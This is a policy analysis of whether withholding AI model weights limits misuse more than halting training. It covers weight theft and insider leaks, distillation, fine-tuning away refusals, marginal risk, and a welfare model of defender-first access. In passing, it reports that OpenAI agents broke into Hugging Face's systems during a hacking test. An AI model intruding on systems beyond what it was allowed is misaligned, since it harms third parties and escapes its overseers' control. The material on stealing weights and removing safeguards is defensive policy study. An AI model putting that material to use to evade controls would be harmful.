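# Whether Controlling the Release of Model Weights Limits Misuse More Than Controlling Training

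## How model weights come to exist, and where each control acts

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models can limit misuse by not training a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or by training it and restricting who gets it. Both decisions concern the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Training control means any rule or decision that stops, limits or shapes a model's training. Release control means any rule or decision about who may obtain or use a model after training.

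Suppose a developer expects its next model to help attackers break into computer networks. It can cancel the training run, or it can finish the run, keep the weights on its own servers, and decide later who can use the model. People who favour cancelling point out that it leaves no weights to steal, leak or publish. Their opponents answer that anyone can already download the weights of other capable models, so cancelling one run may change little for an attacker.

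In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and announced a release on the company's own servers, with the strongest hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

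OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of its models' conduct rather than misuse by people. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, during a test of hacking skill, and the company wanted to harden its training infrastructure. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August and did not cancel Astra. OpenAI therefore relied mostly on release control and on safeguards trained into the model to limit misuse by people.

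### From data to weights

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, programs that pass an input through layers of connected nodes. Each weight sets the strength of a connection. During training, the program produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that more than 100 experts advised on.

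Developers first collect text, images and code, delete duplicates, and filter out some harmful material. They then pre-train the model on this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes this model, which means training it further, usually with far less computation than the original run. Fine-tuning is used to add skills and to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

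Training control can act at any of these stages. A government can forbid runs above some number of FLOP. A developer can cancel a run before it starts, halt it midway, or leave hazardous material out of the data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, rates data filtering among the most durable protections because users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. It also notes that a user can still give the missing material to the finished model, for instance through a search tool.

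Halting a training run is a weaker control than never starting it, because the checkpoints remain. A late checkpoint may already be a capable model, and anyone who copies it can continue training from there. OpenAI learned how well Astra could hack by testing it, so the dangerous weights existed before the company had evidence of the danger. To prevent such weights from existing, a developer must act on a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues stress that new capabilities are hard to predict.

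A cap on large training runs also leaves cheaper ways of improving models unrestricted. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation when a model is used. One such method is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the outputs of a strong reasoning model to fine-tune others. In one case this reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the pre-training of the fine-tuned model. Distillation can also work on a model behind a hosted service, so others can copy some of a model's capabilities even when its weights are private.

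### From weights to users

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A model is closed if the developer keeps this file and answers users' requests from its own or rented servers, and open-weight if anyone can download the file. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most open-weight developers keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for misuse because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

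Several arrangements lie between the extremes, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) draws the decisive line at public download, because the developer can no longer update filters, watch for abuse, revoke access or shut down the service for copies already downloaded. In the table, an API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

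| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted application (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one app or website | Filter, monitor, ban, update, withdraw |
| API (Claude 4) | Build the model into their own software | The same |
| API with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Also adapt the model on the host's terms | The same, and screen the fine-tuning |
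| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and alter the model | Enforce a licence, if it can |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions (BLOOM) | Also study and reuse the training code and data | Enforce a licence, if it can |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | Publish a new version and hope that people adopt it |

A developer can also move along this range over time. Staged release makes a model available in steps, by size, user group or date. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Defender-first access gives selected defenders a model before others, as happened with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full use of Astra's hacking functions included the US government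 and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Both releases began with selected testers, but Z.AI eventually published its weights, while OpenAI planned to widen access through a program it runs itself.

People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight high-end chips, even in compressed form. The chips cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. Renting cloud machines or using a copy hosted by a third party also avoids the need to buy such expensive hardware. A funded group can therefore use a very large model as soon as its weights are published, and everyone else can use it once someone hosts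 it or makes a smaller version.

### What a developer loses on publication

According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face over three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers. But copies on private disks survive, and their owners can post them elsewhere.

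Publication also affects which safeguards against harmful use still work, because many of them need a host. A hosting service can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, limit the rate of use, spot patterns of abuse across conversations, close accounts, and withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer gets no record of how they use it. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but the user can switch them off.

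Other safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly trained refusals and deliberate gaps in the training data. These still work when an outsider runs the model on their own computer, but the outsider can fine-tune the refusals away, as experimenters have often done. Astra has safeguards both inside and outside its weights. OpenAI reports that the model itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also runs classifiers, looks for abuse after the fact, and applies tighter limits to accounts it considers risky. A thief who copied the weights would escape all of these safeguards except the refusals, and could then try to remove those.

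A licence limits misuse less effectively than hosting the model does. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade military use.

Release control also depends on the developer preventing the weights from being leaked or stolen. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta published it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a competent thief would try to avoid detection.

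### Marginal risk, and how it accumulates

How much either control achieves depends on what misusers could do anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a free model writes fraudulent emails as well as the new one does, the new one adds little risk of fraud, because the fraudster already has a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task. Likewise, the marginal risk of a training run is the risk that the new weights would add if they got out. The effect of either control therefore depends largely on the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put this lag at under a year on prominent tests.

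Marginal risk is hard to estimate because it depends on who uses the model and for what, and two assessments agree only if they start from the same baseline. Bengio and colleagues also warn that assessing marginal risk can miss a large increase in total risk, because small increases can compound from one release to the next even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose each of ten releases raised the chance of some attack by 5% over its previous level. After the tenth, the chance would be about 63% higher than at the start. Every developer could still truthfully claim to have added little, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

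This weakens the argument that one developer's restraint is pointless because substitutes exist, since every developer in the chain could make the same argument. It does not show that restraint by one developer works, because most of the increase still happens if the other nine releases go ahead. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the current model.

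### Casual users, organised criminals and states

Statements about misuse often don't specify who the misuser is. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little consistency in how they describe misusers. One company, Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several don't describe a misuser at all. A rough division of misusers into three groups is enough to compare the two controls.

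Casual users have little skill or money. They rely on hosted services, published tricks for getting around refusals, and models that others have already modified. Account bans and the removal of public copies hinder them.

Organised criminals can rent hardware and fine-tune a model, or pay someone who can. Publication gives them a private copy to work on, whereas the developer can monitor what they do on a hosted service. Zhang reproduces a scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND that puts cybercrime syndicates and insiders in the middle, above a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A terrorist cell could belong with the organised criminals or with the casual users, depending on its members.

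States can have resources comparable to a developer's. A control on one company's releases constrains them least, because they may train a substitute or try to steal the weights. The top two of RAND's five tiers cover institutions of this kind.

Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result, which ordinary users then need only download. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", meaning that a model's refusals have been removed. A control that stops only unskilled users may therefore fail soon after the first skilled person gets the weights.

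### What the controls withhold from everyone else

The control that limits misuse more is not necessarily the better policy, because both controls block benefits as well as harms. Open weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings, hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. They can also help with defence. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not join them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop.

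Keeping weights private gives up these uses but preserves what a hosted model can do, while cancelling the training run gives up both. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is now reporting to the software's maintainers. If OpenAI had cancelled the run to keep such a tool from attackers, the maintainers would have had to wait for someone else to find the flaws.

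## What stopping a training run prevents that withholding its weights does not

A developer that finishes a model and withholds the weights has to guard them for as long as it keeps them. A developer that never trains the model has nothing to guard. People who favour training control build their case on this difference:

1. A finished model exists as a file of weights, whether or not the developer releases it.
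2. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough hardware can use the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans.
3. Misusers can get the file, or much of what the model can do, without the developer ever deciding to release it. Outsiders can steal the weights and employees can leak them. Customers can distil the model through its hosted service. The developer's own staff can misuse it, and a new management can publish what the old one withheld.
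4. No developer can rule out all of these events while it holds the file.
5. If nobody trains the model, there is no file to take and no model to copy or use.
6. Cancelling the model therefore prevents some misuse that withholding it leaves possible.

This conclusion applies only to one model's weights, and misusers may be able to get the same capability elsewhere. Showing that training control limits misuse more also requires showing that the developer stopped before dangerous weights existed and that nobody else will soon supply an equivalent model, which are both harder to establish.

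### Danger before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, makes a similar argument about AI companies' safety policies, which it says concentrated on tests just before public release. An AI developer can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally, whereas cars and medicines, which suit such tests, are dangerous mainly when customers use them. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where the law requires strong security long before anything is deployed.

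METR also considers how far a developer can undo each step. Withdrawing a model from public use ends misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops misuse by staff. Halting further training does not remove the risk of theft, because the developer still holds the weights. Deleting every copy would remove that risk, but few companies would willingly delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

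METR asks developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, to secure their weights before building more powerful models, and to avoid developing models that their protections cannot handle. It does not conclude that developers should stop training, but its requests amount to a conditional control on training. How much training this would forbid depends on how well developers can guard weights.

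### Theft, leaks and misuse by staff

Weights that a developer withholds can still be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, lists 38 ways to steal them. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting out-of-date software or guessing a password. Others rely on insiders, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an accomplice hired. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

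A thief also skips the most expensive part of making a model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per roughly 750 words.

RAND defines five levels of security, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In mid-2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". That judgment is now more than two years old, and developers have since improved their security, so it is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of any company's security today. The experts also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would hold against everyone, while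 others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they considered a significant source of risk. RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and having them use software that makes copying difficult. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Any one of those people could still leak the weights, and the weights of at least one leading model, Meta's LLaMA, have already leaked irreversibly.

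Software that prevents the weights from being copied does not stop an employee from misusing the model on the developer's own systems. METR treats this as a separate danger, since staff might have ideological or practical reasons to misuse a model and the public might never learn of it. Developers may also have versions that were not trained to refuse requests, which METR calls "helpful-only". Monitoring internal use reduces this risk, but someone must also monitor the people in charge.

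### What better security would change

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with much of the doomers' case. He accepts that a company only months ahead of its rivals could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. He also expected that companies' gradual security improvements would not stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing the very powerful systems he thought were coming soon.

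He nevertheless thinks developers can protect the weights of their most capable models, because the files are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If a data centre let only ten gigabytes a day leave the building, a thief would need 200 days to send out the whole file. RAND includes such limits at level 4, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought they were very useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use.

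Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it. If a developer met this standard, a rational thief would train a model instead, so cancelling a training run would lose most of its advantage over withholding the weights as a protection against theft. States may still choose to steal. Brundage mentions that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, more than many training runs. RAND warns against reasoning from such totals, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them for far less.

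How much more protection cancelling a training run gives than withholding the weights depends on the attacker. Casual users cannot break into a well-guarded data centre, so withholding stops them about as well as cancelling does unless someone leaks the weights. A state that can steal the weights can often train a substitute too, so cancelling often adds little against it. Cancelling adds most against groups that could steal or buy weights but could never train them, mainly organised criminals. It would add much more if thieves tended to publish the weights they stole, because a single theft would then give everyone access.

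### Copying through the service, and changes of mind

Distillation needs only a model's answers. RAND counts it among the 38 routes, though its experts were very unsure how well the attacks specific to AI would work. Anson Ho gives an early example of how much computation it can save in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. DistilBERT kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Brundage thinks people overrate distillation as a substitute for stealing weights. He points out that even if DeepSeek's R1 did draw on OpenAI's o1, it still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests.

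A developer can train a model and still prevent outsiders from distilling it by not offering a hosted service. But the developer also gives up the revenue and public benefits, which leaves little reason to train the model except internal use.

A decision to withhold weights also binds only the company's current management. Owners can sell, boards can change their minds, and governments can make demands. RAND's level 4 measures include vetting investors and others in positions of influence, which would help against a hostile buyer but not against a sincere change of policy. If the company had never trained the model, new management that wanted to publish it would first have to pay for the training run.

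### Checkpoints

Unmade weights cannot leak, but a developer that halts a run midway still holds its checkpoints, so the halt prevents only the final weights.

A rough calculation suggests how much capability a checkpoint may already hold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 standard tests. Among models trained with the same methods, they found that capability rises with the logarithm of the computation used:

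C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is the training computation in FLOP, b is the quality of the methods and data, and k, about 0.168 on average, is the gain from more computation. Halving F therefore lowers C by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. The leading models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. On these figures, a model trained with half the planned computation is only about two and a half months of frontier progress behind the finished one. Stopping after a tenth of the run would leave it about eight months behind.

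The true loss is probably larger, because Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to finished models. A checkpoint taken mid-run usually performs worse than a model whose developer planned for the smaller budget. It also lacks the later fine-tuning that makes a model useful, although a thief could add that at modest cost. The missing fine-tuning is also a drawback for safety, because a checkpoint from pre-training has no trained refusals for the thief to remove.

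Deleting every checkpoint would make halting a run nearly equivalent to never starting it, but the developer has to find them all. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route and warns that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A developer that plans to resume the run must also keep a checkpoint. OpenAI's largest paused run, for instance, needed a saved state to restart from if it had already begun. During such a pause, a thief could steal the weights, just as under release control.

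### What already circulates

Opponents of training control reply that capable open-weight models already circulate. Neither training control nor release control can recall them. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

Both controls can therefore reduce only a new model's marginal risk. Whether the developer cancels the model or withholds its weights, a misuser loses only the advantage, if any, that the model would have had over the best open model at a harmful task.

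The circulation of open models is a good reason to doubt that cancelling the training of a moderately capable model would reduce misuse. It is an equally good reason to doubt that withholding the model's weights would. Someone who still prefers withholding has to argue that it deprives other people of less, since the developer can still sell access to the finished model.

The risk of theft is also a weaker reason to stop a training run when similar models are freely available. Stolen weights help a misuser only while they are better than the free alternatives. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If that held for dangerous capabilities too, someone who stole a model two years after its training would get little that they could not download. The advantage of cancelling a run over withholding its weights would then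 come mainly from preventing the weights from escaping in the first year or so.

Users can also improve open models after publication by fine-tuning them on new material or on the outputs of stronger models, and a limit on large training runs does not cover this. If a government forbade runs above 10^26 FLOP, someone could still take a published model trained with 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it with 1% as much compute. That is 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit. Fine-tuning can also be cheap, as in DeepSeek's reported $10,000 case.

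Fine-tuning cannot add every capability cheaply, and how much it adds depends on what the original model learned. Neither stopping a training run nor withholding its weights prevents people from fine-tuning models they already have. However, a developer can keep them from using a stronger model's outputs as training data, either by not training the stronger model or by keeping its outputs private.

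### Replacement by a rival

When one developer cancels a model, another may train one with the same capability. A rival with as much hardware and skill could do so within months. A poorer rival has to wait until it can afford the training, and the cost is falling quickly because better methods and data reduce the computation needed.

Cancelling a run does not erase the knowledge behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the know-how that makes training more efficient and identifies 44 ways to acquire it. A developer can lock weights on a few servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, and it can leak through a conference talk or a chat with friends. Brundage agrees that protecting most such secrets would cost too much. The people who designed a cancelled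 run can take the design to their next employer, although a design untested at full scale is worth less than a proven one.

Suppose a developer cancels a run of 10^26 FLOP, and its rival can afford only 10^25. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the rival must wait

t = ln 10 / ln r years.

If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, it takes about 1.3 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the slower rate, in which a model that needed 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. It adds that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3x a year. Together, these two trends cut the dollar cost of training by a factor of about 3.9 each year, so a tenfold drop in cost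 takes about 1.7 years.

The rival's budget may grow as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown 4.1x a year. If a rival's computing budget grew at that rate while the computation required fell 3x a year, the rival would close a tenfold gap in about eleven months.

### How fast the requirement falls

Nobody knows the rate well. Ho and colleagues derived 6x from the same equation they used for capability. They estimated that the quality term b has risen by 0.297 a year among leading models, so with C fixed and k at 0.168, F falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Small errors in k change the answer greatly, and they could measure k in only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Their estimates across the families range from 1x, meaning no fall, to 50x.

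The often-repeated figure of 3x a year comes from an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also cites Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of about 3x by Gundlach and colleagues. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives a much higher estimate. It compares models that reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model, and averages the trends using subjective weightings.

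| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Wait for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI works it out for 10^23 FLOP | 2.2x | 2.9 years |
| Halving every eight months | About 3x | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (range 1x to 50x) | 1.3 years (from 7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) | 1 year (from 7 months to 3.3 years) |
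| MIRI | About 60x | 7 months |

The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, which would make the wait anywhere from 24 years to five months. Epoch AI attributes this range to scarce data. Developers often do not disclose how much computation they used, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so few can be used to track a long trend. The estimates also do not capture all the gains from work after pre-training. They are not fully independent, since Ho led the work behind both the eight-month figure and the 6x estimate.

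A more basic doubt is whether the estimates measure progress that would have happened without larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. These were the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparently steady improvement may therefore have come from applying the same two ideas at ever larger scale. If so, the gains would have been much smaller without growing computation, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out.

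If that is right, the waits in the table may be too short. The rival already uses transformers, so it can't gain from adopting them again while it waits, and it benefits less from them at a smaller scale. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions about real models extrapolate the results by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. It attributes this mostly to better data, which a rival could acquire too.

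Limiting large runs would probably not stop the price from falling. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them even under a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But a count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new network design. If a few changes that work best at large scale produced most of the gain, a limit on scale could slow the fall in price more than Barnett's count suggests.

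A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^23 in five years. To keep preventing it, a government would have to lower its threshold every year and monitor ever smaller data centres.

If a developer stops a training run and a rival trains a similar model instead, the replacement matters less if the rival withholds the weights. The result is then roughly the same as if the first developer had finished its run and withheld its own weights, though the rival's security may be better or worse. If the rival publishes the weights, misusers get the capability whether the first developer stopped training or withheld its weights, and that choice affects only what happens before the rival's release.

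The table compares how misusers could get a capability when one developer finishes a model but withholds it, stops training midway and keeps the checkpoints, or never trains the model.

| Route to misuse | Weights finished and withheld | Run stopped midway, checkpoints kept | Model never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Possible; depends on security | Possible, for a weaker model | Impossible |
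| Leak by an insider | Possible | Possible, for a weaker model | Impossible |
| Misuse by the developer's staff | Possible unless the developer monitors and restricts internal use | Possible, with a weaker model | Impossible |
| Distillation through a hosted service | Possible if the developer offers one | Possible only if the developer offers a checkpoint as a service | Impossible |
| Publication by a later management | Possible | Possible, and it could also finish the run | Only if it trains the model first |
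| Training know-how reaching a rival | Possible | Possible | Possible, though untested at full scale |
| Use and fine-tuning of models already published | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, though nobody can learn from the cancelled model's outputs |
| A rival training the same capability | Possible, and cheaper each year | Possible, and cheaper each year | Possible, and cheaper each year, unless the limit binds the rival too |

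## Models of who is delayed when weights are withheld or never made

Withholding a model and cancelling it both make misusers wait for a substitute. Defenders who wanted the model to find and fix flaws must also wait, possibly longer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint first posted in July 2026, presents a mathematical model of this problem. In it, a developer has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide who gets it.

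### Four policies and three groups

Commey compares four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- Defender-first access: selected defenders get the model for a set period, and then the developer publishes the weights with safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with safeguards such as trained refusals.
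- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes immediately, with few safeguards.

Sophisticated attackers, such as states and capable criminal groups, can remove the safeguards from published weights. If the developer withholds the weights, these attackers look for a substitute, and so do the many defenders the developer has not selected for access, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. Casual misusers take only what they can get easily, so even removable safeguards deter many of them.

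In Commey's model, attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate, λ. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. A sophisticated attacker who still lacks a substitute therefore has about a 1.8% chance of finding one in any given week. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ, which is 1.05 years for these attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Attackers could plausibly be faster because they can use stolen weights, while defenders need a model they can legally use and afford.

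Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. Results calculated from them show how the argument works but are not forecasts of how long anyone would wait.

Each policy gets a welfare score:

W = b/ρ − J − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of people having the model, J is the total harm over time, and I is the one-time expected loss from being unable to undo the release. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. At Commey's value of 0.35, a benefit one year from now counts about 70% as much as one today.

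### Who waits longer, and who gains from publication

If the developer withholds the weights, the share of all future time during which a group has the capability, with later years counting for less, is

F(λ) = λ / (λ + ρ).

At the baseline this is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. Withholding therefore gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a related qualitative argument that restricting open weights without offering a governed alternative may make misuse harder to see without proportionately reducing the risk. Gomes cites a Chinese company that published a strong reasoning model despite severe restrictions on its access to hardware.

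Publication gives the model to everyone at once, but it adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute anyway. The capability that it adds for a group after t years is therefore

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With q = 1 for both, publication adds 0.39 of a unit of expected capability for attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders. By this measure defenders gain more, because more of them would still have been waiting.

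A model that is more useful for attack than for defence can reverse this. At the baseline rates, attackers gain more than defenders after one year if the model is more than about 1.28 times as useful to them. In Commey's baseline, usefulness is 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, a ratio of about 1.16, so attackers gain slightly less (0.43 against 0.47).

The same formula gives nearly a full unit for casual misusers who would never have found a substitute. Commey instead models this group as a steady flow of harm: 0.62 units a year with minimally restricted weights, about 0.24 with safeguards, and about 0.02 under controlled access. The 0.24 figure assumes that safeguards keep deterring 62% of casual misuse. That may be too optimistic, since skilled users already post thousands of models with the refusals removed, and a casual user only has to download one.

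### When broad release beats control

Commey then asks how fast attackers must find substitutes before publishing becomes better than withholding. Suppose that without publication they would never find one. Let S be the amount by which publication then falls short of controlled access, and H the total discounted harm that attackers would do with the model. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, a faster substitution rate reduces the shortfall, because attackers would have done more of that harm anyway. Publication wins when

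H × F(λ) > S.

Writing θ for S/H, the threshold is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so withholding is better only when attackers would need more than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, withholding is better whenever they would need more than about four months on average. At the baseline attack rate, publishing is better if θ is below 0.73.

If θ is 1 or more, which can happen when casual misuse is severe, no threshold exists and withholding is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, publication is better even if those attackers would never find a substitute.

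Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the withheld weights. Withholding no longer affects what that state can do, but it can still prevent casual misuse and irreversible losses. This limits the argument that withholding is pointless because states can get the capability anyway. The developer has to compare these benefits with the protection that defenders lose.

In a fuller version of the model, harm rises faster as attackers get further ahead of defenders. At the baseline, defender-first access scores best at −1.07, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.11, controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted weights at −1.96. The best defender-first period lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

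The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 44%, defender-first access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. Controlled access came first 8% of the time with narrower input ranges and 32% with wider ones. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey picked, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

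Controlled access won in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38% when it was in the highest. The difference was smaller for attackers' substitution rates, with controlled access winning in 25% of cases in the slowest quarter and 13% in the fastest. Within these ranges, the case for withholding depended more on how much casual misuse publication would cause than on how quickly sophisticated attackers could find another model.

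### The chance that a head start works

Defender-first access protects people only if the selected defenders turn the model into working protection before attackers get an equivalent. Let μ be the rate at which defenders build that protection, λ the attackers' substitution rate, and τ the length of the defenders' head start in years.

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two, and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ, gives

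P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the head start ends.

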